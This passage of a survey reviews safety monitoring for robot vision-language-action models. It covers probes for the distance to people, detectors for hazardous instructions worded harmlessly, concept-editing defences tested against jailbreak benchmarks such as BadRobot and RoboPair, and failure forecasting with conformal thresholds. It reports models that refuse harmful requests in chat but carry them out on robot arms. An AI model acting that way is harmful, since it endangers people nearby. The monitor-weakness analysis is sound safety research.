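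Even success at a task that involves a person doesn't show that the policy responds to where the person is. The team also trained the flexible arm to feed someone a marshmallow, using 20 demonstrations in which the person stayed in roughly the same place. A policy could learn this task by always moving to the same coordinates. Seating the person half a metre to the left would test whether it had.

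### Reading the distance to a person

No published study appears to have probed a manipulation VLA for the distance to a person or body part. This is surprising, because distance is one of the easiest quantities to label in a simulator and one of the most useful for a monitor.

The closest result concerns the object the robot is about to grasp. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports linear probes on MolmoBot, a VLA with an action expert, in simulated houses. The probes estimated the distance between gripper and target from the backbone's hidden states, with an error of about 1.3 centimetres within 15 centimetres of the target and about 3.6 centimetres further out. The hidden state encodes the two ranges in almost completely separate directions. Erasing 32 directions that carried the far distance reduced the far probe's R-squared from 0.84 to nearly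 zero, while the near probe still scored 0.71. The researchers found a similar split in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 on real recordings, using the distance to the eventual grasp position.

A VLA's backbone can therefore encode a distance accurately enough for a safety margin of a few centimetres. But imitation training rewards the model for encoding the distance to its target, which it needs for the task, and nothing in a typical demonstration rewards it for encoding the distance to a bystander's elbow. A probe for people would also need to work at both long and short range, since one trained only on distant hands might read the wrong direction in the activations as a hand gets close.

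Robots can get this distance without any probe. *Tripwire* (2026) describes an agent that directs a VLA and sets its own conditions for interrupting it. Every 0.8 seconds, a vision-language model points to the person in the camera images, and the system reads the depth at that point. In the standard version, it halts the VLA if a moving person comes within 0.6 metres, or if someone within 1.5 metres approaches faster than 0.3 metres a second. It allows someone who has stood still for five seconds to be as close as 0.3 metres. The system also uses rear cameras whose images the VLA never receives, so it can detect a person about whom the VLA's hidden states contain no information. Its weakness is that it checks slowly, so somebody walking at 1.2 metres a second covers almost a metre between two checks.

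General vision-language models are also poor at predicting whether a robot is about to touch someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested three of them on classifying the current state and on warning before contact. The best model score on either task was 56 percent on a measure that weights every class equally, compared with 74 percent for a human expert. To be worth having, a probe would have to be faster or more accurate than a monitor built on one of these models, and it would also have to outperform a depth camera with an ordinary person detector.

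### What driving models do about pedestrians

Research on driving has got further, partly because pedestrians are an obvious thing to test. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make pictures that were identical except for one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was there. In all six small models tested, linear probes could distinguish the pictures at layers from the middle of the image encoder to the last language layer. But the signal weakened quickly as the object got farther away, and a model sometimes answered wrongly even though its hidden states contained the answer. These models describe scenes and do not drive, so the study shows only that this kind of backbone can retain information about whether a person is present.

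In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a model that plans a car's path. They edited real street pictures, for example by changing a traffic light, and found sparse features that responded to the edits. Turning individual features up or down changed how hard the planner braked. Only about a third of the variation in the features depended on the picture, alone or in combination with other inputs. The rest came from the car's recent motion and intended route. A probe on such a model could easily learn to detect that the car is already slowing down instead of that there is a pedestrian.

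The clearest evidence that policies may ignore people comes from behaviour. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian from real street pictures and compared the plans of six driving policies, three of them VLAs, with and without the person. As a control, they made the same pictures look like night. In 787 cases, the plan made from the erased picture would have come within a metre of the pedestrian. When the pedestrian was visible, the policies avoided them in only 15 of these cases (1.9 percent), where avoidance meant that the plan shifted by at least half a metre and stayed at least half a metre further from the pedestrian. In a related test on other pictures, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as changing the lighting did.

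These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In most of the 246 scenes the real car was standing still, so the researchers gave the policies a speed of 4 or 8 metres a second, which contradicted the camera footage. The plans also covered only 2.5 seconds, and nobody let the cars drive on to see whether they would brake later. Still, the lighting control is a good idea for robot arms too, because a change in motion when a hand appears means little if a change of lamp has a larger effect.

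### Hands as obstacles

Robot arms can learn to avoid hands, at least in simulation. For *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed realistic models of hands holding objects in the arm's workspace. They trained each VLA on collision-free demonstrations and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot finished the task without touching an obstacle. With unfamiliar objects and hand poses, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts, GR00T N1.6 in 50.0 percent and π0 in 0.7 percent. π0.5 collided in 10 percent of attempts, so most of its failures had other causes, such as getting stuck or running out of time.

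Cui and colleagues also removed the obstacles from a set of tabletop tasks, and π0.5 took a direct route instead of repeating the detours from its training. This suggests that its detours depend on seeing an obstacle, though the obstacles were objects rather than hands. A policy could also pass the hand tests by treating a hand like any other solid object. That would prevent many injuries, but people need more room than boxes do, because a hand can move and injuring a person is worse than denting a box.

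Some training data makes keeping track of people more useful to a policy, because the correct action depends on where they are. In one task from *HABIT* (2026), a dataset in which people and robots share a workspace, a person approaches one of two trays, and the robot has to lift the dishes from that tray so that the person can put a napkin under them. An attempt fails if the robot touches the person or anything the person is holding.

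### A matched-scene test

To test whether a VLA represents a person as something to avoid, researchers could compare scenes that differ only in what is in the robot's planned path: a human hand, a doll's hand or a box of the same size.

The researchers would first run the policy on the empty scene and record the path in its action chunk. They would then place each object in turn on that path, and afterwards 20 centimetres to one side, where the camera can still see it but the arm would miss it. With the empty scene, this makes seven versions of each set-up. All seven should use the same starting noise, and the researchers should repeat the set with many different noise draws. They should photograph or render every version in the same way, so that no version contains editing artefacts that the others lack.

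This test can safely use real hands because the researchers can record the hidden states and the action chunk with the motors off. They can then execute the chunk in a simulator, or on the real arm with a rubber hand in place of the human one.

For the motion, the simplest measure is the gain in clearance, $g$: how much further the path stays from the object's position than the path planned for the empty scene. The extra caution that a hand receives because it is in the way is then

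$$E = (g_{\text{hand, on path}} - g_{\text{box, on path}}) - (g_{\text{hand, beside}} - g_{\text{box, beside}})$$

Suppose the arm adds 6 centimetres of clearance for a hand on its path and 4 for a box, but only 1 for either object when it is off to the side. Then $E$ is (6 − 4) − (1 − 1) = 2 centimetres. If the arm instead added 3 centimetres for a hand off to the side, $E$ would be zero, because the arm would be moving 2 centimetres farther from hands than from boxes wherever they were. Slowing down can be as good a response as a detour, so the researchers should compare speeds near the object in the same way.

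For the hidden states, one probe should separate hands from boxes, and another should separate hands on the path from hands beside it. Both need testing on hands, gloves, skin tones and rooms that were not in the training data. Moving the hand in small steps would also provide the labels for the missing distance probe. The main outcomes would mean different things:

| What the probes find | What the arm does | Most likely explanation |
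|---|---|---|
| No difference between a hand and an empty path | Keeps to its path | The model does not register the hand, or not in a form that a linear probe can read |
| Hand differs from box | Keeps to its path | The model registers the hand but does not act on it |
| Hand differs from box | Avoids hand, doll and box equally | The arm avoids obstacles in general |
| Hand and doll differ from box | Gives hand and doll more room than the box | The model reacts to the shape of a hand |
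| Hand differs from doll and box | Gives only the human hand more room | The model reacts to people, or to a cue such as skin texture |

If the arm does give the hand more room, researchers can test whether the signal the probe reads is the cause. They would take the average difference in hidden states between hand and box scenes and add it to the hidden states of a new box scene. If it is the cause, the arm should then give the box as much room as it gives a hand, and a random change of the same size should not have this effect.

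The test would be worth running on π0.5 before and after training on collision-free demonstrations like those of Cui and colleagues. If hands are readable in both versions but only the later one avoids them, the policy learned to use information it already had. If hands become readable only after this training, a danger probe for people would have little information to use in a VLA that has never had to avoid anyone.

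## Dangerous tasks described in harmless words

The instruction "Place a metal fork in the microwave" contains no alarming words. Both objects are ordinarily harmless, but metal in a running microwave can spark and start a fire. A filter that looks for words like "stab" or "poison" would let the instruction through. A camera monitor might too, because both objects belong in a kitchen.

Robot models seldom refuse tasks like this. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested nine agents that use language models to plan a robot's household tasks. The best agent rejected only 10 percent of the hazardous tasks, and five rejected none. Some newer models do better. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested models in scenes where following the instruction would cause harm, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in 57 to 59 percent of these episodes. Overall, however, the twelve vision-language models refused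 in 27.3 percent of episodes, and 37.4 percent ended in harm. Among the VLAs, only OpenVLA stayed still in any hazardous episodes (4.4 percent), and it also completed none of the safe tasks.

A model that refuses in conversation may still comply when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), two models refused 76 and 100 percent of harmful requests in text but none in their 201 trials on a real robot. A monitor could still detect the danger if the model's hidden states encode it.

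### A probe on the planner

PRISM, a linear probe from July 2026, reads the hidden states of a language model that works as a robot's planner. The planner receives an instruction as text and breaks it into steps for another system to carry out. PRISM takes the hidden state $x$ from one layer and converts it into a probability of danger:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

Its developers trained and tested it on 600 household instructions from SafeAgentBench, 300 safe and 300 unsafe. They classed the 113 unsafe instructions that contained any of 25 keywords, such as "break", as openly harmful, and the other 187 as physically harmful. The fork instruction would belong to the second group.

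The table compares PRISM on the smallest planner, Qwen2.5-3B, with three alternatives: a classifier given only word counts, weighted so that rare words matter more; the planner itself, asked whether the instruction is safe; and Llama Guard, a model that screens text for chatbots.

| Monitor | Openly harmful tasks caught | Physically harmful tasks caught | Safe tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 93.8% | 81.3% | 13.7% |
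| Word counts | 94.7% | 70.1% | 19.7% |
| Asking the same model | 98.2% | 86.6% | 27.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PRISM's accuracy stayed between 86.2 and 87.7 percent with planners of up to 32 billion parameters. When asked directly, the larger planners caught more of the physically harmful tasks (up to 95.7 percent) but also flagged up to 39 percent of the safe ones.

PRISM does better than asking the model mostly because of where its threshold is set. When the developers set the threshold so that PRISM flagged as many safe tasks as the 3B planner did, PRISM caught 91.4 percent of the physically harmful tasks and the planner caught 86.6 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. PRISM still takes about half as long, because the planner doesn't have to generate an answer.

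More troubling, a classifier that used only word counts caught 70 percent of the tasks whose danger was supposed to be physical. Unsafe instructions in this benchmark evidently use different words from safe ones, so much of PRISM's score may come from vocabulary.

### Two directions for danger

The developers also tested whether the planner represents open and physical harm in the same way. They trained one probe to separate openly harmful tasks from safe ones and another to do the same for physically harmful tasks, then measured the angle between the two probes' weight vectors. In Qwen2.5-3B the angle was about 76 degrees, on a scale where 0 means the directions are identical and 90 means they are unrelated.

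The angle of about 76 degrees overstates how much the two kinds of harm differ. A few hundred examples are too few to determine a direction precisely among thousands of numbers, so even two probes for the same thing would differ. To measure this effect, the developers randomly divided the 300 unsafe tasks into groups of 113 and 187, trained a probe on each group, and repeated this 200 times. The angle between the paired probes averaged about 60 degrees, so only the remaining 16 degrees or so are evidence that the two kinds of harm differ.

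Even this difference may come from vocabulary, because the keyword rule guarantees that the two groups use different words, while random groups have similar vocabularies. The angle also depends on the method used to compute the directions. When the developers drew a line from the average safe task to the average task of each unsafe group, the two lines were only 49 degrees apart. They found similar probe angles in two other small models, 77 degrees in Phi-3.5-mini and 71 in SmolLM2-1.7B, but completed the random comparison only for Qwen2.5-3B.

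A probe trained only on openly harmful tasks caught just 20 to 33 percent of the physically harmful ones, depending on the size of the Qwen planner. A probe trained only on physically harmful tasks caught 68 to 85 percent of the openly harmful ones. A chatbot's harm detector adapted for a robot is therefore likely to miss most instructions like the one about the fork.

### When the words cannot give the answer away

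Research on text models had already given reason to distrust such probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious requests and got more than 98 percent accuracy on familiar data. A classifier based on single words and short phrases usually got more than 95 percent. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless requests, because they had largely learned to recognise how malicious requests are phrased.

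PRISM's developers built a test in which no single word shows whether a task is unsafe. It pairs 48 household objects with 38 places, and a pair counts as unsafe only if a property of the object and a property of the place together cause harm, such as ignition or electrical damage. The developers kept 650 pairs, chosen so that every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe pairs. They then used these pairs to write 10,000 sentences, with the same sentence patterns for safe and unsafe pairs.

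Four combinations are enough to show why this defeats a word counter:

| | In the microwave | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| **Metal fork** | Unsafe | Safe |
| **Cup of water** | Safe | Unsafe |

A classifier that gives each word a danger score and adds up the scores can't rank both unsafe sentences above both safe ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The unsafe pair and the safe pair each contain "fork", "microwave", "water" and "laptop", so their total scores are equal whatever score each word gets. Raising the score for "fork" to catch the first unsafe sentence raises the score of the safe sentence about the fork on the laptop by the same amount.

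A linear probe also adds up scores, one for each number in the hidden state, so it can succeed only if the network has already combined object and place into a new feature. The results fit this explanation. Word counts scored 0.497, and a probe on the planner's input layer scored within a few thousandths of that, while PRISM reached 0.905 at layer 25.

The 0.905 is still an overestimate. Each pair appears in about 15 sentences, so an ordinary random split puts the same pairs in both the training and test sets, and the probe can memorise that fork and microwave go with "unsafe". When the developers shuffled the labels among the pairs, which removed the link to physical danger but left the pairs memorisable, the probe still reached 0.735.

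They therefore tested the probe on pairs whose sentences had all been kept out of training. PRISM's AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.398 with shuffled labels and 0.254 for word counts.

The balancing produces these scores far below chance. If the unsafe fork-and-microwave sentence is removed from the table above, "fork" and "microwave" each occur only in a safe sentence, so a word counter wrongly predicts "safe" for the removed sentence. If the safe fork-and-laptop sentence is removed instead, it wrongly predicts "unsafe". The fair comparison for 0.718 is therefore 0.398, the same probe's score under the same conditions without any physics. The balancing also pulls PRISM towards wrong answers, so 0.718 may understate what the hidden states contain. However, the developers chose layer 25 using all the pairs, including those they later tested on, which may have raised the score a little.

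This is the best evidence so far that a language model's hidden states contain information about danger that isn't in the individual words. However, the probe's training data included every object and place in the test, just not in the same combinations, so the test doesn't show how the probe would perform on an unfamiliar appliance.

PRISM is also far from being a usable monitor. On a fixed sample of 2,000 sentences, it missed 31 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 35 percent of the safe ones. Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, when asked directly, missed no more than 13 percent of the unsafe sentences but flagged 71 to 89 percent of the safe ones. Some of these false alarms may be reasonable disagreements with the labels, which the developers assigned to the sentence pairs using a hand-written table of physical mechanisms. They did not report how often independent people agreed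 with the labels.

### What the instruction leaves out

PRISM receives only the instruction, not the camera image or the planned motion. Its score therefore can't reflect whether the "fork" is plastic or whether the cup being moved to the laptop is empty, and the score is the same whether the robot carries out the instruction gently or violently.

Adding images brings new shortcuts. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined five public benchmarks in which danger is supposed to depend on both the picture and the request. In all five, the picture alone revealed much of the answer, and in one, simple colour statistics separated safe from unsafe examples perfectly.

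Their own test pairs a safe or hazardous scene with a request to describe something or to act. For example, serving spoiled food is unsafe, but describing it or serving fresh food is fine. Only one of the four combinations is dangerous, and a rule that uses only the picture or only the request can rank it first in at most half of the groups of four. Linear probes on two vision-language models ranked it first in 95.8 and 93.0 percent of groups.

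This control is easier than the one for PRISM because a probe can pass it by adding two scores. If a hazardous scene scores one point and a request to act scores another, the dangerous combination gets two points and every other combination gets fewer. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues encoded picture and text separately and gave a probe both sets of hidden states side by side, the probe still ranked the dangerous case first in 93.0 and 85.9 percent of groups. The models keep both pieces of information, but the test doesn't show that they combine them. The probes also transferred poorly, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67 on other benchmarks.

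Neither study used a VLA. Robot training might well erase a signal that an ordinary language model has. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found signs of this for a different kind of hidden danger. They gave a harmful reason for each of five ordinary kitchen tasks in a simulator. In one, the cream cheese goes into the bowl because someone wants a dog to fall ill. The harm was implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly, and each version had a harmless counterpart of similar length.

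π0.5 completed 95 to 97 percent of the tasks whatever the reason. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 attempts, which would look like caution if it hadn't failed with harmless reasons too. Its training had paired each task with one fixed instruction, and an extra sentence was enough to make it fail.

The researchers then trained probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions. The probes were almost perfect in the language and vision-language models that the two VLAs were built on. After robot training, AUROC for implied harm fell by 0.20 in π0.5 and 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT, but AUROC for blunt harm fell by only 0.03 and 0.14. Used as a monitor, the probe on π0.5 flagged 12 percent of the instructions with implied harm, while human readers recognised the intent in 82 percent.

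Here too, word counts scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the near-perfect probes may have been detecting vocabulary. The drop is harder to explain this way because all the models received the same text, but robot training may have weakened the model's representation of the words rather than any representation of harm. An object-and-place test on a VLA before and after robot training would help separate these two explanations, but nobody appears to have run one.

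### Turning down dangerous concepts

*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a probe by editing the hidden state when it detects danger. It is based on the idea that few things a robot can do are truly dangerous, so a short list of concepts should be enough to control them.

To build the list, a vision-language model names the objects in a robot dataset, such as *bowl*, *knife* or *gasoline*. A language model then writes about 40 robot instructions for each concept and rates how harmful the concept is, from 0 to 1. The researchers run these instructions through the VLA with an image and record the last layer's hidden states. For each concept, they keep the direction along which its hidden states vary most (the first principal component). The standard set-up has 128 directions, which form the columns of a matrix $D$.

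This method may not find the direction for *knife*, because it takes the direction in which forty sentences about knives vary most, and the knife is what they have in common. To check, Wen and colleagues retrieved the ten new episodes with the strongest reading for each of seven concepts. On average, 88 percent matched the concept, compared with 26 percent for random directions. The directions do seem to follow their concepts, though they may also pick up other things.

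While the robot runs, SAFE-Dict describes each hidden state $h$ as a mixture of the concept directions:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_2^2$$

The first term makes the mixture match $h$. The second pushes most of the amounts in $z$ to zero, so that only a few concepts take part, and the third keeps the solution stable when two directions are similar. The harm score adds up the amounts, each multiplied by the concept's harmfulness $w_i$:

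$$s(h) = \sum_i w_i \, |z_i^*|$$

If the score exceeds 0.85, SAFE-Dict takes the eight concepts that contribute most and reduces each by 60 percent. It then puts the hidden state back together, including the part that the concepts could not explain:

$$\tilde{h} = Dz' + (h - Dz^*)$$

Suppose the instruction is to hand a knife to a child. The hidden state contains 0.9 of *knife*, with a harmfulness of 0.8, and 0.7 of *child*, with a harmfulness of 0.5. The score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.07, so SAFE-Dict cuts the amounts to 0.36 and 0.28 before the model computes the action. If the knife were going into a drawer and *drawer* had a harmfulness of zero, the score would be 0.72 and SAFE-Dict would leave the amounts unchanged.

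### Results and costs

Wen and colleagues tested two VLAs on Libero-Harm, for which they rewrote LIBERO instructions to include a hazard. Three other benchmarks tested vision-language models that plan a robot's actions. The attacks in BadRobot and RoboPair disguise a harmful request or interfere with how the model turns it into actions. The table shows how often the dangerous behaviour succeeded.

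| Benchmark | Model | Undefended | SAFE-Dict | Effect on other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm | OpenVLA | 84.7% | 7.8% | Success on safe tasks fell from 78.6% to 75.8% |
| Libero-Harm | π0.5 | 86.3% | 9.1% | Success on safe tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.9% |
| BadRobot | Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8% | 6.3% | – |
| BadRobot | Qwen2-VL | 29.5% | 5.4% | – |
| RoboPair | LLaVA | 50.3% | 19.5% | Validly written actions rose from 66.0% to 73.5% |

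SAFE-Dict's gain over earlier defences varies. On BadRobot, it did far better than the best alternative, which left Llama-3.2-Vision at 63.6 percent. On RoboPair, the same alternative reached 20.3 percent, almost the same as SAFE-Dict.

The largest drop in task completion was on IS-Bench, where dangers arise during a long household task. Qwen2.5-VL completed 66.5 percent of tasks without SAFE-Dict and 59.2 percent with it. A prompt that told the model to put safety first reduced completion to 29.8 percent. Wen and colleagues also report that "safe success" rose from 27.3 to 72.5 percent with SAFE-Dict. They define this as completing the task and meeting every safety condition, but 72.5 percent is more than the 59.2 percent of tasks completed, so the figure is probably a share of completed tasks. If so, the model completed about 43 percent of all tasks safely with SAFE-Dict and 18 percent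 without it.

On Libero-Harm, SAFE-Dict was compared only with the safety prompt, which roughly halved the rate of dangerous behaviour. Many of the rewritten instructions contain words such as "gasoline-filled" or "poisoned", so a plain word filter might have done as well as SAFE-Dict. Others, such as putting a metal mug in the microwave, describe the danger in harmless words, as in the fork example, but the results don't show these separately.

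The low success rates on dangerous tasks also have two possible explanations. Turning down *gasoline* may remove the robot's plan to put gasoline on the stove, or the score may just be good at detecting dangerous tasks, and any sizeable edit just before the action would have made the robot fail. Safe tasks would still succeed even then, because SAFE-Dict leaves the hidden state alone when the score is low.

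One of the researchers' own checks favours the second explanation. When they rated every concept equally harmful, *bowl* as much as *gasoline*, dangerous behaviour on Libero-Harm succeeded in 8.4 percent of attempts, compared with 7.8 percent under the original ratings. The difference is well within the uncertainty. On IS-Bench, however, equal ratings lowered task success from 59.2 to 52.1 percent, so the original ratings mainly help harmless tasks succeed.

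Another test weakened one concept at a time inside the model. When *knife* was weakened, dangerous behaviour on knife tasks fell by 56.8 percentage points, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by only 1.4. But in those harmless tasks the knife was absent or unimportant to safety, so there was often little to weaken. A random edit of the same size, made whenever the score exceeds the threshold, would be a better comparison.

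### Whether harm lies in single concepts

A small dictionary of concepts works well on these benchmarks. Increasing it from 32 to 128 concepts reduced the success rate of BadRobot attacks from 10.8 to 6.0 percent, and doubling it again made almost no difference. But the dictionary has to suit the tasks. With Qwen2.5-VL on Libero-Harm, 27.6 percent of dangerous tasks succeeded when the dictionary was built from IS-Bench, compared with 10.9 percent when it was built from Libero-Harm itself.

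The harder problem is that SAFE-Dict's harm score is a sum over concepts, like the word counter's. If the amount of *fork* in the hidden state depends only on whether there is a fork, and likewise for the other concepts, the score can't separate the harmful pairings of fork or water with microwave or laptop from the harmless ones. It could separate them only if the amounts changed with the pairing, which Wen and colleagues did not test.

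"Hand the knife to the child" and "take the knife away from the child" both involve the concepts *knife* and *child*, so both could exceed SAFE-Dict's threshold. If the second did, SAFE-Dict would interfere with an action that makes the child safe. Wen and colleagues count *child* among the harmful concepts, so the edit would also weaken the model's representation of the person it most needs to keep track of. When an adult asks for the knife, the danger depends on whether the robot offers the handle or the blade, which a list of objects doesn't capture.

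In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in danger. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it hands a baby a toy or a knife. They trained four VLAs on the safe versions only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, π0 handed over the safe object in 89 percent of attempts and the dangerous one in 82 percent.

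Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the robot reached the point where harm was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. In simulation, π0 completed 33 percent of the dangerous tasks but reached that point in 61 percent. SAFE-Dict's results on Libero-Harm count only completed dangerous behaviour, so they could leave out such near misses.

Training on examples of refusal cut the average rate of dangerous completions on the real arm from 39.6 to 0.4 percent, with no loss on the safe tasks. However, the refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. The failures that remained in simulation were mostly in pairs whose two versions look and sound alike, including the pair with the baby. The policy may have learned which situations to avoid without learning why. A natural next step would be to probe the hidden states on both versions of each pair, since the movement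 is nearly the same and only the danger differs.

A separate model can also classify each task as safe or dangerous from the image and the instruction. In Chen and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-32B flagged 83 percent of the dangerous cases and 14 percent of the safe ones. It flagged every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

Running such a judge all the time takes a lot of computation for a robot's own computer. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes running the computationally heavy checks only when a lighter one finds a problem. A probe trained on successful attempts predicts from the VLA's hidden states which object the robot is about to grasp, and a mismatch with the intended target triggers the other checks. In simulation, this reduced running time by up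 to 40 percent compared with a system that always runs every check. The probe could catch a robot that reaches for the knife when told to fetch a spoon. But in the fork and microwave example, the robot reaches for the object it was told to take, so the probe would find no mismatch.

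## Forecasting task failure from hidden states

Danger is hard to label. PRISM's labels came from a hand-written table, and most of the accident videos were artificial. Task failure is much easier to label, because a simulator records it automatically and an observer can usually judge it quickly. That is probably why researchers have trained many more probes for task failure than for danger.

Gu, Ju and colleagues started this line of work with *SAFE* (2025). They trained one small network to estimate, at every step, the risk that a VLA would fail, and tested it on tasks not in its training data.

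### A risk score at every step

The researchers ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on a range of tasks, saved the last layer's hidden states at every step, and labelled each rollout a success or a failure. Nobody had to mark when a failure began. In π0 the last layer belongs to the action expert, so the network reads a nearly finished motion. The simpler of SAFE's two versions adds up a score for each step:

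$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $e_\tau$ is a vector that summarises the hidden states at step $\tau$, $g$ is a two-layer network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. The risk score is the running total of the step scores, so step scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Training raises the risk score throughout failed rollouts and lowers it throughout successful ones. The other version replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

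LIBERO ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing attempt runs until the time limit, so a detector could separate successes from failures perfectly just by counting steps. Gu and colleagues therefore cut all LIBERO attempts at a task to the length of the shortest one before scoring them.

The table gives AUROCs for the simpler version. The last column shows the best result from methods that use only the model's proposed actions, for example by sampling ten action chunks and measuring how much they disagree.

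| Model and test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Actions only, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.654 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.737 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.380 |

In two of the three LIBERO tests, the actions alone predicted failure slightly better than the hidden states did. But SAFE, which reads the hidden states, added less than a millisecond per step, while drawing ten chunks for the action-based method made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. On the real arm, the researchers tried only a single-chunk version of the action-based method, which did worse than guessing.

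The drop from 0.868 to 0.642 on the Franka arm matters most for household use. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and held back three tasks at a time. They suggest that failures in such varied tasks have little in common. In LIBERO, by contrast, π0-FAST usually failed by moving its arm into an odd pose outside the camera's view. SAFE may have learned to detect that pose, which would help it predict failures in new LIBERO tasks but not a failure to close a drawer.

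### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recorded successes to limit false alarms. A simplified version starts by averaging the risk scores of some successful runs at each checkpoint. Suppose the averages at three checkpoints are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The engineers then take nine other successful runs and record the largest amount by which each run's score exceeded the average at any checkpoint. Sorted, these amounts are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20.

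If $\alpha$ is the share of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm, and $n$ is the number of recorded runs, they pick the value in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.14. They add this margin to the average at every checkpoint:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
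|---|---|---|---|
| Average of successful runs | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Threshold | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| New run | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The robot stops at the third checkpoint. A score of 0.30 is acceptable at the second checkpoint but would have stopped the robot at the first. SAFE's full method also widens the margin at moments when successful runs vary more.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new run is a success under the same conditions as the nine recorded ones, its largest excess is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.14 only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10. This rate is an average over possible sets of nine recordings, and an unlucky set can produce a higher one. The argument works for any score, even a random one, so the guarantee doesn't cover how many failures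 the monitor catches.

The limit applies to a whole run rather than to each step, which makes a large difference in practice. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) fitted a linear probe that separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the warning threshold so that only 5 percent of individual steps in ordinary runs exceeded it, but the probe still produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per ordinary run. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such runs. The AUROC also overstates the probe's performance, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same tasks and starting positions, with part of the image blacked out. When they shifted the image instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

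Conformal calibration assumes that the new run and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their conditions don't reveal which is which. A new task breaks this assumption. As a result, when SAFE used thresholds from familiar tasks, three of the five benchmarks had alarms in more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the successful runs on unseen tasks.

### Clutter, new objects and reworded instructions

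In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) deliberately violated the assumption and tried to correct for the effects. They added distracting objects to familiar scenes, had ChatGPT reword the instructions, and ran the unchanged VLA under these conditions. SAFECAST is SAFE with these extra runs added to both its training and its calibration data. The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, an altered version of LIBERO. The tests on a real Franka arm included clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

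The table gives two measures, each averaged over a range of values of $\alpha$. F1 is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct.

| Model and test | F1, SAFE → SAFECAST | F1 of always predicting failure | "ROC-AUC", SAFE → SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.80 |
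| π0, Franka arm | 0.41 → 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.26 → 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.67 |

The values in the last column can't be compared with AUROCs elsewhere, because Rajaprakash and colleagues traced the curve by changing $\alpha$, and the resulting thresholds may cover only part of the range of false-positive rates. A value below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean a monitor is worse than guessing. Only the changes within a row are informative, and the largest, for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

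SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row, but its F1 score for π0 on the real arm was only 0.54, while a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.73. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a realistic setting for a robot that people want to use, SAFE scored 0.17 and SAFECAST 0.30, so both probably missed most failures.

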